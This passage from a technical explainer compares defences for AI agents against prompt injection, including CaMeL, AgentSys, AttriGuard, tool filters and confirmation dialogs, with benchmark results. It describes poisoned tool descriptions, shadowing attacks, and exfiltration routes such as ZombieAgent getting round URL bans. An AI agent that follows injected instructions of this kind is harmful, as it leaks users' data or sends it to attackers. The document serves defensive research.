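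This search may have been weaker than the original. It defeated Meta SecAlign in only 25% of cases, while the original search by Nasr and colleagues did so in 96%. The smaller number of attempts explains little of the gap, because the original search needed a median of 37 attempts when it succeeded. The two teams used different cases, which may explain some of it. The adaptive test also used a stricter form of rewriting than the main tests, though the stricter form lowered the task completion rate on GPT-4.1-mini by only about three percentage points.

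The goal of every successful attack on AttriGuard was to get the agent to visit a website. The search reduced the payload to a hint that more information was available there, and following such a hint can be a sensible part of the user's task. The visit did no further harm in the benchmark, but ZombieAgent got data out of ChatGPT through such visits alone.

### Checking the tools themselves

A defence that checks only tool results won't detect a malicious tool description. *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2026) tested eight defences against three attacks that don't use tool results. The first puts an instruction in the user's message, as a pasted prompt might. The second adds an instruction to every tool's description. The third splits the instruction between the tools' descriptions and their code, which the models could also read.

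The tests used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 172 requests that each required one correct tool call. An attack counted as successful if the model called the attacker's function instead. Without a defence, the first attack worked 56 to 94% of the time on three models and never on Granite 3.3. The second worked 12 to 95% of the time. The third worked 74% of the time on Qwen3 8B and at most 2% on the others.

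The best defence against the malicious descriptions was to replace them with new ones that a separate model wrote from the tools' code. Both tool attacks then failed on all four models. But operators of outside MCP servers don't have to share their code, so a developer often couldn't use this method.

Another defence adds a secret code to the name of each approved tool, and the runtime rejects any call without the code. This blocked every call to the attacker's function, although the models still generated those calls. It wouldn't stop a shadowing attack, which misuses a tool the developer has approved. Llama 3.2 3B couldn't copy the codes reliably, so the runtime wrongly rejected half of its calls, compared with 1 to 3% for the other models.

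Two defences sometimes made the description attack more likely to succeed. Disguising the names in the tools' code cut the attack's success rate on Granite 3.3 from 51% to 19%, but raised it on Llama from 23% to 38%. Choosing the tool by its similarity to the request, instead of letting the model choose, raised the rate on Granite 3.3 from 51% to 99%.

The other four defences use a model called Granite Guardian to look for trouble:

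| What the guardian checks | Safe cases flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 0% | All message attacks, no tool attacks |
| The tools' descriptions and code | 22% | All tool attacks, 22% of message attacks |
| Whether the call fits the request | 11–13% | 41–93% of message attacks, 8–76% of tool attacks |
| Whether the available tools fit the request | 47% | All message attacks, 40–43% of tool attacks |

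The last check flagged tool attacks less often than it flagged safe cases. The detection rates also overstate how well the defences work, because the payloads openly claimed to be urgent orders from an administrator. Dolcetti and colleagues conclude that these defences aren't ready for real use.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A developer can also arrange the agent so that the model making decisions never reads the stranger's email. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues did this in CaMeL, published in 2025. One model sees the user's request and fixes the plan before the agent reads any mail. For the mail assistant, the plan is to read the unread messages, summarise them and show the result. A second model reads the messages and writes the summary. The stranger may fool the second model, but that model can't call tools, and the plan doesn't include a call to `send_email`.

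CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it against rules before a tool call. If the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to Ben, a rule could accept an address the user typed and refuse one from a stranger's email.

In the notation of the formula for an agent's next call, CaMeL's plan is M(D, T), so it doesn't depend on tool results. It does depend on the tool descriptions D, because a model can't plan without knowing what its tools do, so a poisoned description could still influence the plan.

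He and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both tested CaMeL with fixed payloads, and no attack succeeded. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. Five of them had helped develop CaMeL, but their reason for excluding it follows from its design, since a payload can't change a plan that already exists.

Writing the full plan in advance makes the assistant less flexible. If the user asks it to do whatever her manager's latest email says, it can't plan every step before reading the email. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 58% to 38% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 60% to 37% on Llama 3.3 70B. Wen and colleagues measured a larger loss on GPT-4o-mini, from 64% to 30%. Both sets of results come from teams promoting their own defences, who had little incentive to get the best out of CaMeL, but both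 show a large loss.

A related design, IPIGuard, also plans ahead but lets the agent use read-only tools at any time. In He and colleagues' tests, it completed 74% of tasks on Gemini, and fixed attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time.

AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, lets the main agent plan as it goes but keeps raw tool results out of its context. When the main agent calls a tool, it specifies the fields to return, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the result in a separate context, returns those fields and is then deleted. If the worker tries to use a tool that changes something, a validator compares the call with the user's request. The validator doesn't see any tool results, so instructions injected into them can't reach it directly. If the validator rejects the call, another model removes instruction-like text from the result and the worker starts again.

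Wen and colleagues removed parts of AgentSys to see what each contributed on GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |
| Separate contexts only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Validator and text removal, shared context | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Separate contexts, text removal from every result | 50.9% | 0.2% |

Separate contexts provided most of the protection. The validator made AgentSys more useful by limiting text removal to suspicious results, since removing text can delete information the task needs.

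Wen and colleagues report that AgentSys also resisted adaptive attacks, but its boundary has gaps. A field can contain free text, as a summary must, so an instruction could pass through it to the main agent. The main agent also checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON, not that it matches the declared fields. The validator ignores read-only tools, so if the developer's software classes `open_url` as read-only, a worker could open an attacker's address without a check. ShadowLeak took data out of ChatGPT by getting the agent to open such an address.

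### Permissions, confirmations and web addresses

Permissions can stop the attack even after the model has followed the instructions in the email. If the assistant has no access to `send_email` while it summarises mail, the runtime rejects the call. In a simple version, called a tool filter, a model chooses the necessary tools based on the user's request before the work begins. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the filter reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 22–30% to 6–8%. The share of tasks the agent completed rose by 3 percentage points on gpt-oss-120b and fell by 11 points on Qwen3-32B.

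This small change gives a lot of protection, but it doesn't help if the task needs the tool that the attacker wants. Progent, a system that applies rules to individual tool calls, also lets some attacks through. In Wen and colleagues' tests, it cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 7.2%, and agents still completed almost as many tasks.

A confirmation prompt lets the user stop a tool call. When the assistant asks whether to send the latest invoice to an unknown address, the user can refuse, as long as the dialog shows the full address and she reads it. But Cursor's dialog once hid the stolen data, and many Claude Desktop users chose "Always Allow".

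False alarms make users less likely to read the assistant's questions carefully. Suppose the mail assistant makes 50 calls a day and asks the user about every call that a checker flags. If the checker had the 11% false-alarm rate of the call check by Dolcetti and colleagues, she would get five or six needless questions a day. If one call in a thousand were malicious and the checker caught them all, she would see about 110 false alarms for every real attack. For AttriGuard, He and colleagues suggest asking the user about flagged calls instead of blocking them, which would let some legitimate calls through but add more questions. Their tests had no human users, so they don't show how soon people would stop reading the questions.

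Limits on web addresses don't stop the forwarded invoice, because it leaves by email. They can stop leaks through `open_url` or a picture, depending on the rule. OpenAI's ban on altering addresses blocked ShadowLeak, but ZombieAgent got round it by having the agent choose among complete addresses. A list of approved sites is stricter, but it also blocks any new site the user needs, and EchoLeak still got data out through a Microsoft service on such a list.

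### Tasks, time and money

He and colleagues tested many of these defences on Gemini 2.5 Flash under the same conditions, so their results allow a fairer comparison than figures from separate studies. They also tested PromptArmor, which uses an ordinary language model to remove injected instructions from tool results. The fixed-attack column shows the average over four payloads.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | Seconds per task |
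|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | Not tested | 11.5 |
| PIGuard | 34.8% | 0.9% | 52.5% | 6.7 |
| PromptArmor | 54.4% | 0.5% | 29.5% | 21.1 |
| MELON | 54.4% | 0.3% | 82.0% | 16.6 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 6.6% | 32.4 |
| IPIGuard | 73.9% | 3.4% | Not tested | 102.9 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | Not tested | 165.5 |

AttriGuard has the best combination of figures, but its own developers produced them. On Llama 3.3 70B, it completed 54% of tasks, compared with 60% for the undefended agent. The loss was larger on travel tasks, at about 20%. These tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and every call has to pass the test, so AttriGuard has more chances to block a legitimate call.

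The delays were measured in runs under attack. PIGuard looks faster than no defence partly because it removes text the agent would otherwise process, including some that the task needs. CaMeL's delay of almost three minutes might not matter for a report the user reads the next morning, but it would be annoying in a chat.

Vendors charge by the token, so extra processing also costs money. On Gemini, the undefended agent read 11,924 tokens and wrote 811 per task, while the agent with CaMeL read 126,572 and wrote 22,727. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, a task would cost 1.6 cents without a defence and 24 cents with CaMeL. AttriGuard would cost 1.7 cents, but this leaves out the extra models that rewrite the results and judge the calls. The figure for the undefended agent includes some tokens spent on the attacker's work.

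### False data inside a permitted call

Even under the strictest design, an agent can send the user's contract to the wrong person if a stranger posing as her lawyer has emailed her a new address. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence would not stop a similar attack, in which a user wants to pay a doctor and the agent finds an attacker's address under the doctor's name.

The other defences may not stop it either. A model trained to treat the email as data can still use a false address from it. ParseData looks for a correctly formatted email address, and the attacker's address is correctly formatted. AttriGuard's rewriting preserves facts, so the second run would probably produce the same call to the same address. In AgentSys, the worker returns the address in the field the main agent specified. CaMeL correctly plans to look up the lawyer's address and send the contract there, and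 the attacker supplies the address without changing that plan.

CaMeL at least records that the address came from an email. A rule could then allow only recipients in an address book that strangers can't edit. But people often get a new contact's address by email, so the rule would also block legitimate messages. The assistant could instead ask the user to approve each new recipient, but she would have to notice that the address isn't her lawyer's.
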